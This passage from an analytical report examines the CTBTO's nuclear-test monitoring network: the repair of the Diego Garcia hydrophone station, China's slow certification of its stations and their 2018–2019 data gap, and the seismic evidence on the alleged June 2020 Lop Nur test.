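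The case of HA03, on Chile's Robinson Crusoe Island, supports this explanation. A tsunami knocked out the station on 27 February 2010. The Secretariat surveyed the damage that August, and the station was working again in February 2014, four years after the tsunami and a month before the cable broke at HA08. Repairing HA03 may have seemed more urgent because the whole station was out of action, while HA08 had lost only half of its capacity.

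Cost was another obstacle. Lawrence and colleagues write that hydrophone stations cost much more to install or repair than any other type of IMS station. CTBTO's account of the repair does not include a price. According to CTBTO, the United States and Britain made the resources available, with additional support from Denmark, Finland, Israel and Slovakia. Under the treaty's rules, the organization, not the host, is supposed to pay for maintaining a hydroacoustic station, but HA08 depended on voluntary support.

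The money might also have been wasted, because the only way to test the hydrophones was to hire a ship, bring up the cable and connect them to power. If the hydrophones had been broken, a new cable would have been useless unless they were replaced too. The Secretariat and outside experts spent years studying these risks, and in 2025 the Secretariat was still inspecting the ship, testing equipment on shore and ordering the cable.

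The CTBTO concludes from this success that repairing an old station can be better than replacing it. The repair avoided the cost of a complete rebuild, but the northern hydrophones have been in the water since 2000 and are six years past their design life, so it is uncertain how long the benefit will last.

### Making the next repair easier

Other hydrophone stations are also ageing. The table lists the end of each station's 20-year design life and the problems that Lawrence et al. and Haralabus et al. describe.

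| Station | Location | Installed | Design life ends | Known problems |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| HA08 | Diego Garcia | 2000 | 2020 | Northern cable broken from 2014 to 2026 |
| HA01 | Cape Leeuwin, Australia | 2001 | 2021 | Corroding cable protection near the shore |
| HA10 | Ascension Island | 2004 | 2024 | One failed hydrophone in the southern group |
| HA11 | Wake Island | 2007 | 2027 | None listed |
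| HA03 | Robinson Crusoe Island, Chile | 2003, rebuilt 2014 | 2034 | Lost in the 2010 tsunami; ships' anchors could damage the cable |
| HA04 | Crozet Islands, France | 2016 | 2036 | None listed |

Haralabus and colleagues expect the underwater equipment to last more than 20 years. Waves and moving sand damage the part near the shore most, so engineers inspect it every three to five years and repair it when necessary.

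The hydrophones in each group are connected in a single string, which a ship can lay reliably in one operation, but nobody can later replace just one hydrophone. The Secretariat is developing a modular version with connectors that a remotely operated vehicle can unplug under water. A ship would still lay the whole string at once, and the vehicle would be needed only for repairs.

Engineers have successfully tested a first prototype of the latch that disconnects a hydrophone unit from the cable. The complete system needs more testing, and the Secretariat may use parts of it for the first time when it next repairs an underwater failure.

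The new modular design would have reduced the financial risk of the repair at HA08, because a crew that found a dead hydrophone could have planned to replace that unit without replacing all three. It would not have prevented the failure, because the break was in the main cable, which a ship would still have had to find and splice.

### The dispute over the Chagos Archipelago

Mauritius claims the Chagos Archipelago, and the CTBTO labels facilities there "BIOT/Chagos Archipelago" (BIOT is the British Indian Ocean Territory). In May 2025 Britain and Mauritius signed an agreement that would transfer sovereignty to Mauritius and let Britain continue to run Diego Garcia for an initial 99 years. The transfer can take effect only after both countries ratify the agreement.

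The dispute may already affect discussions in Vienna. In its August 2025 statement, the G77 asked that the construction, maintenance and relocation of IMS stations respect the territorial integrity of states. The statement did not name a station, and its wording could also apply to other disputed territories. The statement did not stop the work at HA08. RN66, a radionuclide station in the same territory, was also receiving new equipment in 2025.

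Britain could remain responsible for HA08 even if sovereignty passed to Mauritius, provided Mauritius and the other signatories accepted this. The treaty allows a state to take responsibility for a station outside its own territory, as the United States does in Antarctica.

### How much data reaches Vienna

Availability across the whole network averaged about 90% in 2024, weighted by the number of certified stations of each type. Trends since then have been mixed, according to G77 statements from March and August 2026. The availability figures measure the share of data that arrived, without checking the digital signatures.

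| Network | Average in 2024 | Trend reported in March 2026 | Trend reported in August 2026 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 87.8% | Up | About the same |
| Auxiliary seismic | 84.1% | Down | Up |
| Hydroacoustic | 84.5% | Up | Up |
| Infrasound | 97.5% | Down | Down |
| Radionuclide particles | 95.5% | Up | Down |
| Noble gases | 87.3% | Up | Up |

The fall in auxiliary station availability reported in March suggests that problems elsewhere outweighed the gains from stations that returned to service in 2025. The later rise may partly reflect the repairs, but the statements include no percentages or causes. The European Union also described availability in the first half of 2026 as high, but repeated its concern about the frozen budget.

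The broken cable at Diego Garcia explains only part of the low hydroacoustic figure for 2024. If all of HA08's data had counted as missing and the other ten stations had performed perfectly, the average would still have been 90.9%, so other stations must also have fallen short.

Some data also arrive late or not at all because of problems with the communications network. Its contractor's target is 99.5% availability over any 12 months, but availability in 2025 was 96.6%. This is equivalent to about 12 days without a connection at each site, compared with less than two under the target.

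CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations, including recapitalization projects to keep old stations running. Excluding those stations, availability was 99.6%, just above the target, so the contractor's links performed about as well as required.

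## China: from no data to partial certification

China signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and has not ratified it. The treaty assigns China 11 stations and a laboratory. None of them sent data to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna until January 2014. The Secretariat certified the first Chinese station in December 2016 and the sixth in 2025.

### The twelve facilities in 2026

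CTBTO's *Country Profiles* gives the status of each facility. The dates come from announcements by CTBTO and the Chinese government.

| Code | Location | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS12 | Hailar | Primary seismic | Certified November 2017 |
| PS13 | Lanzhou | Primary seismic | Certified November 2017 |
| AS20 | Baijiatuan, Beijing | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| AS21 | Kunming | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
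| AS22 | Sheshan, Shanghai | Auxiliary seismic | Installed, certification begun October 2025 |
| AS23 | Xi'an | Auxiliary seismic | Installed, certification begun October 2025 |
| IS15 | Beijing | Infrasound | Under construction |
| IS16 | Kunming | Infrasound | Certified 2025 |
| RN20 | Beijing | Radionuclide | Certified December 2017 |
| RN21 | Lanzhou | Radionuclide | Certified December 2016 |
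| RN22 | Guangzhou | Radionuclide | Certified September 2017 |
| RL6 | Beijing | Radionuclide laboratory | Planned |

At the end of 2025, eight stations in the network were installed but not certified, including the four Chinese auxiliary stations. IS15 is the only infrasound station that the Commission counts as unfinished but the research fellows did not list as unbuilt.

The profile describes China's facility agreement as "to be concluded", but the Secretariat can visit stations in China without one. Its 2025 maintenance programme included visits to RN21 and RN22, according to CTBTO.

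### What China sent during the trials of the 1990s

North and Stead record that the seismic trial that ran alongside the treaty negotiations lasted from 1 January 1995 to 20 February 2000, when the IDC in Vienna took over from the experimental centre near Washington. China took part, but probably in a limited way.

Besides transmitting from primary and auxiliary stations, countries could send supplementary data from their national networks. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-quatrième session* (May 1996) reported that Bulgaria, China and Hungary had begun to do so, bringing the number of countries supplying such data to 23. These data often consisted of a country's own analysis of earthquakes and explosions, so they could not replace a continuous recording that the centre could examine itself.

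It is less clear whether any Chinese station transmitted continuously. A table in the same document lists three primary stations that China had promised, with data available in "1995/1996". But the column includes planned dates as well as past ones, such as July 1996 in Argentina's entry, two months after the document appeared. Countries had promised 55 primary stations in total, but only 43 were supplying data, and the table does not show whether any of those were Chinese.

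By August 1996, 32 of the 50 primary stations planned for the treaty were taking part, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-cinquième session* (1996). A copy of the treaty's list at Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, a research institute at Columbia University, shows Hailar and Lanzhou as single three-component stations due to become arrays. China therefore had to build largely new stations at both places, even if the old ones were among the 32.

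### Built but not connected

China built up its stations over the following decade. In August 2013, a few days after becoming head of the Secretariat, Lassina Zerbo went to Beijing on his first official visit to a host country. CTBTO's *China’s Foreign Minister Wang Yi reaffirms commitment to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2013) reported that ten of the 11 stations would be in place once the infrasound station at Kunming was finished. The ten had cost about $11 million, and none was connected to Vienna.

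A month later, CTBTO's *Technical training for Chinese station managers* described ten stations as operational. That count was probably one too high, because CTBTO still expected the Kunming installation to finish in 2014, and Marty dates its completion to January 2017.

At least one of the unconnected stations was already producing useful measurements. RN21 at Lanzhou detected fission products from the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, almost three years before any Chinese station sent data to Vienna. Its measurements helped the authorities inform the local population, as the station's operator recalled in CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016).

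At the decisive meeting in Beijing, Zerbo and Zhang Yulin agreed that the stations would begin to supply data. Zhang was deputy head of the military's General Armament Department, which oversaw China's technical cooperation with the Commission. CTBTO wrote that the two sides had spent two years discussing "technical and other issues" over the data, but did not say what the other issues were.

In September 2013 Chinese station managers went to Vienna for two days of training. They learned how to keep stations running in harsh conditions, but much of the course was about contracts for testing and evaluation, the trial period before certification. The first data arrived on 1 January 2014, less than five months after the meeting in Beijing, according to CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014).

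### Five certificates in twelve months

Only some Chinese stations began transmitting in 2014. By December 2016, when the Secretariat certified RN21, five other stations were regularly sending data. The Secretariat certified four more in 2017: RN22 on 13 September, the arrays PS12 and PS13 on 27 November, and RN20 on 8 December (CTBTO, *2017*).

The two nine-element arrays filled a gap in the seismic network's coverage. The one at Hailar, in north-eastern China, is about 1,150 km from North Korea's test site. The three radionuclide stations filled a similar gap. Two were designed to measure noble gases as well as particles, although China had argued during the negotiations that noble gas equipment was too expensive for the network.

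Nearly three years passed between the first Chinese data and the first certificate, and nearly four before the Secretariat certified the arrays. A new infrasound station usually needs six months to a year of testing. The Chinese process was slow, even considering that the operators were new to the procedure and that some of the stations may have started transmitting later than January 2014.

Zerbo returned in January 2018 to celebrate the certificates. CTBTO's *Remarkable progress* reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, committed China to certifying more stations, and the Arms Control Association's *Five Chinese Test Detection Stations Certified* quotes him as willing to "promote the construction and certification of follow-up stations". The five certified stations stopped sending data in 2018, and China did not receive another certificate for more than seven years.

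### The route through Beijing

At each of the Hailar and Lanzhou arrays, a central recording facility collects the signals from all nine elements and sends them to China's national data centre in Beijing. The centre relays them to the IDC in Vienna over what CTBTO calls "an independent subnetwork". The treaty allows such a relay. CTBTO does not describe the route for the radionuclide stations.

The relay lets the host stop data from both arrays at a single point, without sending anyone to Hailar or Lanzhou. A host that owns a station can also switch it off on site, so a direct link to Vienna would make an interruption slightly harder to organize but could not prevent one.

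Changing the data would be much harder, because the stations' digital signatures would expose any alteration made in Beijing if the IDC checked them.

The host could also check the data before sending them and hold back anything embarrassing. It would have to decide within the five-minute limit for delivery, or the IDC would see that data from Beijing were routinely late. Withholding only the recording of a particular explosion would leave a gap just when stations in other countries registered a signal. A government that knew the time of a test in advance could make the gap less suspicious by faking a power failure some hours before the test.

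A station or national data centre needs to store only seven days of recordings, far too few to fill a gap like the one that began in 2018. The IDC can recover the rest only if the host has kept the older recordings and chooses to send them.

### The interruption of 2018 and 2019

The gap became public in April 2020, when the US State Department was about to release a summary of its annual report on arms control compliance. Michael Gordon of the Wall Street Journal broke the story, according to The Diplomat's *What’s Behind US ‘Concerns’ About Possible Chinese Nuclear Testing?* (2020), and Fox Business carried his article as *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*. In the summary, the department accused China of "blocking the flow of data" from its monitoring stations. It gave this as one of several reasons to suspect very small nuclear tests at Lop Nur, along with extensive digging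 at the site and the use of chambers that can contain an explosion.

The U.S. State Department (2020) published the full report in June. The department stated that China had "frequently" blocked data, even after certification, and that China's certified stations had sent no data for more than a year before resuming in August 2019. It concluded that these and other activities raised concerns about whether China was observing the "zero-yield" standard, which the United States interprets as banning any experiment that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small.

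The Commission's spokeswoman confirmed to the Journal that all the certified stations stopped transmitting data in 2018, after testing and certification were complete. In August 2019 the Commission and the Chinese operators finished negotiating contracts for the work that follows certification, and all five stations resumed transmitting. She said there had been virtually no interruption since September 2019.

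These accounts agree on the main dates. If the data stopped in 2018 and had been missing for more than a year by August 2019, the interruption lasted between 12 and 20 months. The State Department dates the stations' certification to 2018, but the Commission's own announcements place it in 2016 and 2017. The accounts disagree mainly about the cause and whether there were other interruptions. "Frequently" implies several, but the State Department's public text gives dates for only one.

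The day after the summary appeared, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, called the accusation "totally unfounded" and "made of thin air", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) also quotes him as saying that China stood by its moratorium on testing and had made important contributions to the Commission's work. Neither account includes an explanation from him of why the stations had stopped transmitting.

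The Commission's explanation fits how it pays for stations, since an operator normally needs a new contract after certification. Without one, the Chinese operators had no agreed payment or terms for sending data. The five stations belong to at least four institutions, including the earthquake authorities' Institute of Geophysics and public health bodies in Beijing and Gansu. A shared contract problem would explain why all five stations stopped sending data and resumed when the negotiations ended.

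A government order would also explain the lack of data. The operators are public institutions, and China could have told them to keep transmitting during the negotiations. It may have withheld the data to get better terms. The Commission has not published the points in dispute, so outsiders cannot tell which side was being unreasonable.

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, is too generous in describing the interruptions as part of the normal process of certifying stations. The data stopped after certification, when a station is meant to start delivering data permanently. CTBTO had explained at the time of the 2013 training that certified stations would have to meet the 98% standard for data availability. A break of a year or more at all five stations was an exceptional failure, whatever its cause.

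The missing data were also weak evidence of a nuclear test. In its full report, the State Department acknowledged "other, more plausible explanations" for the gap but said the United States could not rule out prohibited activity. The Washington Times (2020), however, reported that the department contended Beijing was hiding test data by blocking the sensors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* called the case against China vague and circumstantial, and noted that the State Department's report gave no public evidence of a test. A classified annex held more information, so outsiders cannot judge the whole case. The following year's report, issued under a new administration, still criticized China for not being transparent about its test site but did not repeat the charge about the stations, according to the Arms Control Association's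 *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

Switching off the Chinese stations would have been an incomplete way to hide a test, because the array at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, which the negotiators upgraded to improve coverage of Lop Nur, does not depend on China for its data. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that the United States now accuses China of conducting a test in June 2020, ten months after the Chinese stations resumed transmission.

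North Korea's last declared nuclear test was in September 2017, before the interruption, so there is no known nuclear explosion from which to judge what the missing data would have added. The Secretariat still lost data from two of its 45 or so certified primary seismic stations and from three radionuclide stations for at least a year. It had just announced that these stations filled important gaps in the region.

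### Certification resumes

IS16, the infrasound station at Kunming, became China's sixth certified facility in the second half of 2025, more than eight years after it was completed. CTBTO (2025) does not list it among the stations certified by 30 June, and Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, handed over its certificate in Beijing on 24 October.

The pandemic explains part of that delay, because a certification team has to visit the station and China kept its borders largely closed until January 2023. The contract dispute over the other stations may have kept the Secretariat from certifying IS16 in 2018 or 2019, before the borders closed.

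On the same day in October, Floyd and a senior Chinese official attended a ceremony for the auxiliary stations AS22 and AS23. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2025) describes the ceremony as the launch of their certification. The stations did not receive certificates there, and CTBTO still lists both as installed only. There is no published timetable for the other two auxiliary stations, at Beijing and Kunming.

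### Testing the explanations for the delay

China had no legal duty to send data, which made it easy to wait. This is a common explanation for the delay, but it does not show why China wanted to wait. A former analyst at the organization pointed out in 2013 that, since the treaty was not in force, China "has no legal obligation to provide data to anybody", as the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to share blast detection data with Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation* reported. The same was true in January 2014, when China began to send data, and most other hosts had already sent theirs without any such obligation.

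Concern about military secrets is a more plausible motive, because the armed forces have been involved at every stage. Zerbo reached the 2013 agreement with an official of the General Armament Department, and in 2016 and 2018 he met generals from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Floyd's programme in October 2025 included the defence ministry, according to Global Times (2025). A civilian institute may run a station, but it evidently did not decide on its own to connect it.

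The same former analyst said that China had been especially reluctant to share radionuclide data. Such data can reveal more about a nuclear programme than seismic recordings, because they identify the substances released. Yet three of the first five stations certified in China, including the very first, were radionuclide stations. If these data were the main concern in the 2000s, the government had changed its mind by 2016. Most of the stations that still lack certificates are seismic stations, which produce less revealing data.

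Technical standards can explain some of the delay. China had to turn two single seismic stations into arrays, and its operators needed training before testing could begin. But RN21 was working in 2011, and data began to flow within five months of the political agreement, so most of the equipment must have been ready, or nearly ready, by 2013. Technical problems explain the testing between 2014 and 2017 better than they explain the years without any data.

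Contracts are the best-documented cause of the interruption in 2018 and 2019, and may have been among the "other issues" in the talks from 2011 to 2013. They may also help explain which stations China has finished. By 2025 every completed Chinese station whose running costs the Commission pays was certified, but none of the four auxiliary stations were. China has to pay the auxiliary stations' ordinary running costs itself, so certification brings their operators more obligations and little money. The Secretariat may also have given priority to stations that contribute continuously. The pattern fits cost and priorities better than a wish to hide seismic data, since the primary arrays at Hailar and Lanzhou record much more than the auxiliary stations would.

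### What changed in 2013

North Korea conducted its third nuclear test in February, China appointed Wang Yi as foreign minister in March, and Zerbo took over the Secretariat in August. These events may explain why China agreed when it did, but they cannot explain why it began to negotiate, because talks about the data had been under way since 2011.

The North Korean test gave China a practical reason to cooperate. The network had detected the explosion without Chinese stations, but there was little radioactive evidence. According to CTBTO, its noble gas stations were the only ones in the world to detect any radioactivity from the test, and other experts could not tell whether the bomb had used plutonium or uranium. More stations close to North Korea would improve the chance of finding out next time. Xu Guangyu, a researcher at the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, told the South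 China Morning Post that sharing the data was a warning to North Korea.

Xu also thought that a more active role would let China press the United States to ratify the treaty, while China itself would not ratify before the Americans did. Sending data suited that position because it let China show support for the test ban without accepting a binding obligation, and stop if it wished, as it did in 2018.

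Zerbo's part is harder to assess. CTBTO's announcements feature his visit prominently, as expected from his own organization. He made China his first destination and obtained the agreement of the military department whose consent he needed, but others had been preparing for two years before he arrived. The published evidence shows that the military had agreed by August 2013, but not whether the new Secretariat head, the North Korean test or a settlement of the earlier disputes persuaded it.

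## The June 2020 event near Lop Nur: what missing or distant stations cost

In February 2026 the United States accused China of testing a nuclear weapon at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association, this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a treaty signatory. The public evidence is a weak signal from one IMS station, the seismic array PS23 at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, which is too little to show whether the source was an explosion or an earthquake.

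### The American case and China's denial

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February. He said China had concealed its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a device inside a large underground cavity. The cavity keeps much of the energy from passing into the surrounding rock, so the seismic waves are weaker.

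His colleague Christopher Yeaw said in Washington on 17 February that PS23 had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT at Lop Nur, about 720 km away. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reports that Yeaw ruled out an earthquake, said the data did not fit a mining blast, and saw very little possibility that the event was anything but "a singular explosion". WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that he would not estimate the explosion's size or say whether the United States had other intelligence. In March the Washington Post reported that US intelligence agencies believed China had conducted a series of very small tests, according to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*.

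China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own nuclear tests. President Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. That plan gives the United States a possible motive for the accusation but does not change the seismic data.

The signal was much smaller than those from earlier Chinese tests. *Site-Specific Threshold Monitoring (SSTM) applied to the Lop Nor test site* (Lindholm, 2002) lists tests with magnitudes between 4.7 and 6.5. Even the smallest of these produced waves about 90 times as large as those from the June 2020 event.

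### The Commission's two statements

On 6 February Robert Floyd, the head of the Secretariat, said the IMS had not detected any event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. In a second statement on 17 February, he said the IMS had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 on 22 June (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify events consistent with a nuclear test of about 500 tonnes or more. These two were "far below that level", so the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

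Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the two events only in the later statement. One possible explanation is that the signals at 9:18 were not in the IDC's regular bulletin, and analysts had little reason to examine that minute until Yeaw named it. Kitov found only one event in the region in that day's bulletin, at 10:38 with a magnitude of 3.87, which he considers too strong to be the alleged test. The two statements are compatible, but readers could easily take the earlier one to mean that the network had recorded nothing.

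Floyd also gave coordinates for both events. Osugi points out that they are more than 100 km from the test site. They are also about 59 km apart, which matters for the interpretation in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published by the Berlin research institute SWP. The paper attributes the first signal to a nuclear explosion and the second to the collapse of the resulting cavity, although it calls the available evidence inconclusive.

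The coordinates neither support nor rule out a cavity collapse. A cavity cannot collapse 59 km from the explosion that damaged it, but an error of about four degrees in the direction measured at PS23 would account for the whole distance. Earthquakes can also occur in close succession, as Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes.

### What one array can show

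PS23 is a sensitive station at a quiet site. An array can locate an event on its own because it measures the direction of the waves and the delay between the faster and slower ones, which gives the distance.

In September 2020, long before the accusation, two researchers at the Kazakh institute that runs the station tested how accurate such locations are. Соколова and Великанов (2020), in *Современный мониторинг сейсмических событий из района испытательного полигона Лобнор*, reported that the institute had processed about half of the events near Lop Nur from PS23 alone. They compared the Kazakh locations with those from China's national network, whose stations are closer and surround the area better. The two sets differed by a median of 48 km and a maximum of 130 km. The Commission's coordinates therefore do not rule out the test site, but PS23 alone cannot confirm that the event happened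 there.

Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes partly by the waves they produce. An explosion pushes rock outwards and mainly produces compressional waves, while the sliding rock in an earthquake produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, found strong compressional waves in the PS23 recording, which would fit an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can look the same from a single station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

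This is because earthquakes send out more energy in some directions than in others. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022), a study of a magnitude 4.8 earthquake in the same area, found clearer signals at stations in central Asia and Alaska than at stations in China, probably because of this effect. Good recordings from several directions would show whether the June 2020 event had the more even pattern of an explosion.

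They would not necessarily show that the explosion was nuclear. The Kazakh researchers identified five coal pits in the area, one of them 15 km north of a place where China had tested weapons in vertical shafts. Most of the events they studied occurred between 6:00 and 13:00 GMT, during local working hours, and many were probably mining blasts. The June 2020 event fits this timing and the usual size of such blasts, which rarely exceed magnitude 3.

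Соколова and Великанов also explain that blasts about 700 km away register too poorly for shear and compressional waves to be compared reliably from Kazakh recordings alone. Yeaw's firm rejection of a mining blast is therefore hard to justify from PS23's data alone. He said he had looked at additional data but did not publish any.

### Searching for other traces

Kitov looked for weaker signals by reprocessing IMS data from 21 to 23 June 2020. His method, waveform cross-correlation, compares new recordings with the signal of a known event at the same station. Two events close together produce waves of similar shape, so the method can detect a signal that barely rises above the noise. Kitov used 76 known events as references and searched an area of western China that includes Lop Nur.

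He found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, and he attributed most of the candidates to open-pit mining and other industry. He knew only the alleged date, not the time, and did not identify any candidate as the test. An automatic process produced the results, so analysts would have to check them before accepting any as real events.

Kitov's work is more informative about what the regular bulletin misses. The number of earthquakes normally rises steadily as magnitude falls. The IDC's bulletin for this region lists more than 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025, but the count starts to fall short of that trend below about magnitude 4. The Kazakh bulletin for the area around Lop Nur is complete down to magnitude 2.5, even though it relies heavily on an IMS station.

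The Kazakh centre accepts events recorded by one array, while the IDC normally requires several stations. Much of the difference between their bulletins may therefore come from these rules rather than from missing data. The IDC's stricter rule excludes false events, but it probably also excluded two real ones in June 2020.

Recordings of past nuclear tests would make better references than recordings of earthquakes or mining blasts. Two experts quoted by the Arms Control Association believe that with such recordings the IMS could detect new explosions of a few tonnes or less at a known test site. Getting them from PS23 would be difficult, because China's last declared test was in 1996 and the array was not certified until 2002. Analysts would probably have to use recordings from older and more distant stations.

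Evidence from other sources is also inconclusive. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They add that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in the tunnels without leaving visible signs. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, found no sign of an explosion in public seismic data.

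Nobody has announced detecting radioactive material from the event. Kitov considers leaks likely after a test in hard rock, because gas can escape through cracks, so a detection would have been strong evidence of a test. The lack of one is weaker evidence against a test, since a small explosion releases little material and the rock may have contained it.

### What explosion would produce magnitude 2.75?

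The scale of NORSAR's 2007 map of the network's coverage gives a rough way to convert magnitude into yield. It equates magnitude 3.2 with about 60 tonnes of explosive and magnitude 4.0 with 400 tonnes. A straight line through these points gives

M = 1.48 + 0.97 × log₁₀ Y

where M is the magnitude and Y the yield in tonnes, for an explosion in full contact with the rock. For magnitude 2.75, Y is about 20 tonnes. On the same scale, the Commission's level of 500 tonnes corresponds to magnitude 4.1, close to the point where Kitov finds that the bulletin becomes incomplete.

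This estimate is uncertain for two reasons. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude would halve or double the estimated yield, and the Kazakh and Chinese magnitudes for the same event often differ by that much. The formula also extends the map's scale to explosions smaller than those the map covers. If a tenfold increase in yield added only 0.75 to the magnitude, instead of 0.97, the estimate would be about 9 tonnes.

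Other estimates are similar. Osugi gives NORSAR's range as 3 to 15 tonnes, while NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, suggested in an interview perhaps tens of tonnes. SWP gives the US estimate as 10 tonnes.

If China muffled the explosion, its true yield was larger than its apparent yield. According to a 2012 US National Academies report cited by the Arms Control Association, a cavity in salt had reduced the apparent yield of one test by a factor of 70, and the expected factor in hard rock was 20 to 40. Kitov cites factors of about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities. The table multiplies three estimates of the apparent yield by these factors.

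| Where the explosion took place | Reduction factor | NORSAR: 3–15 tonnes | US estimate: 10 tonnes | Map scale: 20 tonnes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In full contact with rock | 1 | 3–15 | 10 | 20 |
| Long, tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 | 15–150 | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–600 | 200–400 | 400–800 |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 210–1,050 | 700 | 1,400 |

The case in the bottom row is the least likely. China's underground tests took place in granite and other rock, although Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suited to decoupling because it is a salt lake. The Kazakh researchers describe the hills around the site as mainly conglomerate and sandstone with some granite.

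A large cavity would also have required major excavation. Kitov estimates that hiding 1 kiloton takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, 200 to 400 tonnes would need a radius of about 12 to 15 metres, and China would have had to remove between 6,700 and 13,400 cubic metres of rock. Satellite images from the years before the test might show that work, but the pair from March and June 2020 would not if China had finished digging by March.

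SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes points to a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This reasoning is circular. The yield is that high only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that it was hiding a nuclear test. If the explosion wasn't muffled, the signal could have come from a few tonnes of ordinary explosive, as the independent analyst Christopher Wright told Science.

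Decoupling exposes a weakness in the 500-tonne figure, because a 500-tonne test in a large rock cavity would look like an explosion of only about 12 to 25 tonnes. According to the National Academies, tests of 100 to 1,000 tonnes can help a country improve its weapon designs. A successfully muffled test could therefore be militarily useful and still fall far below the level at which the IMS can identify it.

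The reduction factors are based on few experiments. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of testing that Washington alleges took place at Lop Nur.

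### Could China's IMS stations have helped?

China had two certified seismic stations in June 2020, the arrays at Lanzhou and Hailar. In April 2020 the Commission reported that both had sent data almost without interruption since September 2019. They were probably transmitting on 22 June, but Floyd's statement of 17 February does not list the stations that were. DiNanno and Yeaw are not reported to have accused China of withholding data on 22 June.

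China's IMS stations were badly placed to help, even with perfect data. The table gives their approximate distances from the test site, based on the location of each station's city.

| Station | Status in June 2020 | Distance from Lop Nur |
|---|---|---:|
| PS23 Makanchi, Kazakhstan | Certified | 750 km |
| PS13 Lanzhou | Certified | 1,450 km |
| AS23 Xi'an | Not certified | 1,950 km |
| AS21 Kunming | Not certified | 2,250 km |
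| AS20 Beijing | Not certified | 2,300 km |
| PS12 Hailar | Certified | 2,550 km |
| AS22 Shanghai | Not certified | 3,100 km |

Lanzhou is almost twice as far from the site as PS23. As a rough rule, waves weaken with the square of the distance, so the signal at Lanzhou would have been about a quarter as strong as at PS23, where it was already weak. The array may have been working normally and still recorded nothing useful. A missing signal there would therefore be weak evidence that China had interfered with the data.

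This geography results from the 1996 compromise over stations at test sites. The compromise came with an upgrade of Makanchi, without which there might be no public seismic evidence. But it also left the network dependent on one array for the smallest events at Lop Nur.

### Would continuous auxiliary data lower the threshold?

Auxiliary stations have to send data only when the IDC asks for it, and a signal at just one primary station may never prompt the IDC to ask. The IDC could avoid this problem by collecting auxiliary data continuously and using it to detect events.

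Foreign auxiliary stations would help more than Chinese ones in this case. Ala-Archa in Kyrgyzstan and Kurchatov in Kazakhstan are about 1,170 and 1,280 km from Lop Nur, closer than Lanzhou. The four Chinese auxiliary stations are all at least 1,950 km away and would probably add little for an event of this size.

Lindholm describes an experiment by NORSAR that gives an idea of the possible gain. The institute took recordings of four earlier events near Lop Nur, scaled them down to magnitude 3.0 or 3.5, and hid eight copies in a day of real data. A program then combined data from arrays and single stations, including Kurchatov but not Ala-Archa, to calculate the largest event that could have gone unnoticed at each moment. The program flagged six of the eight copies, and the other two were clearly visible in the data. Analysts would have had to check at most 10 to 15 peaks a day to find all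 eight.

Individual arrays generally had limits between magnitude 3.2 and 3.8, while the combined network reached about 3.0 or slightly better. That improves on the best array by about 0.2, which on the map's scale lowers the limit from 60 tonnes to 37. This may overstate what auxiliary stations would add, because some of the single stations were not in the IMS and part of the gain came from combining the arrays with each other. The test also did not include PS23, which recorded the weaker event of June 2020 by itself.

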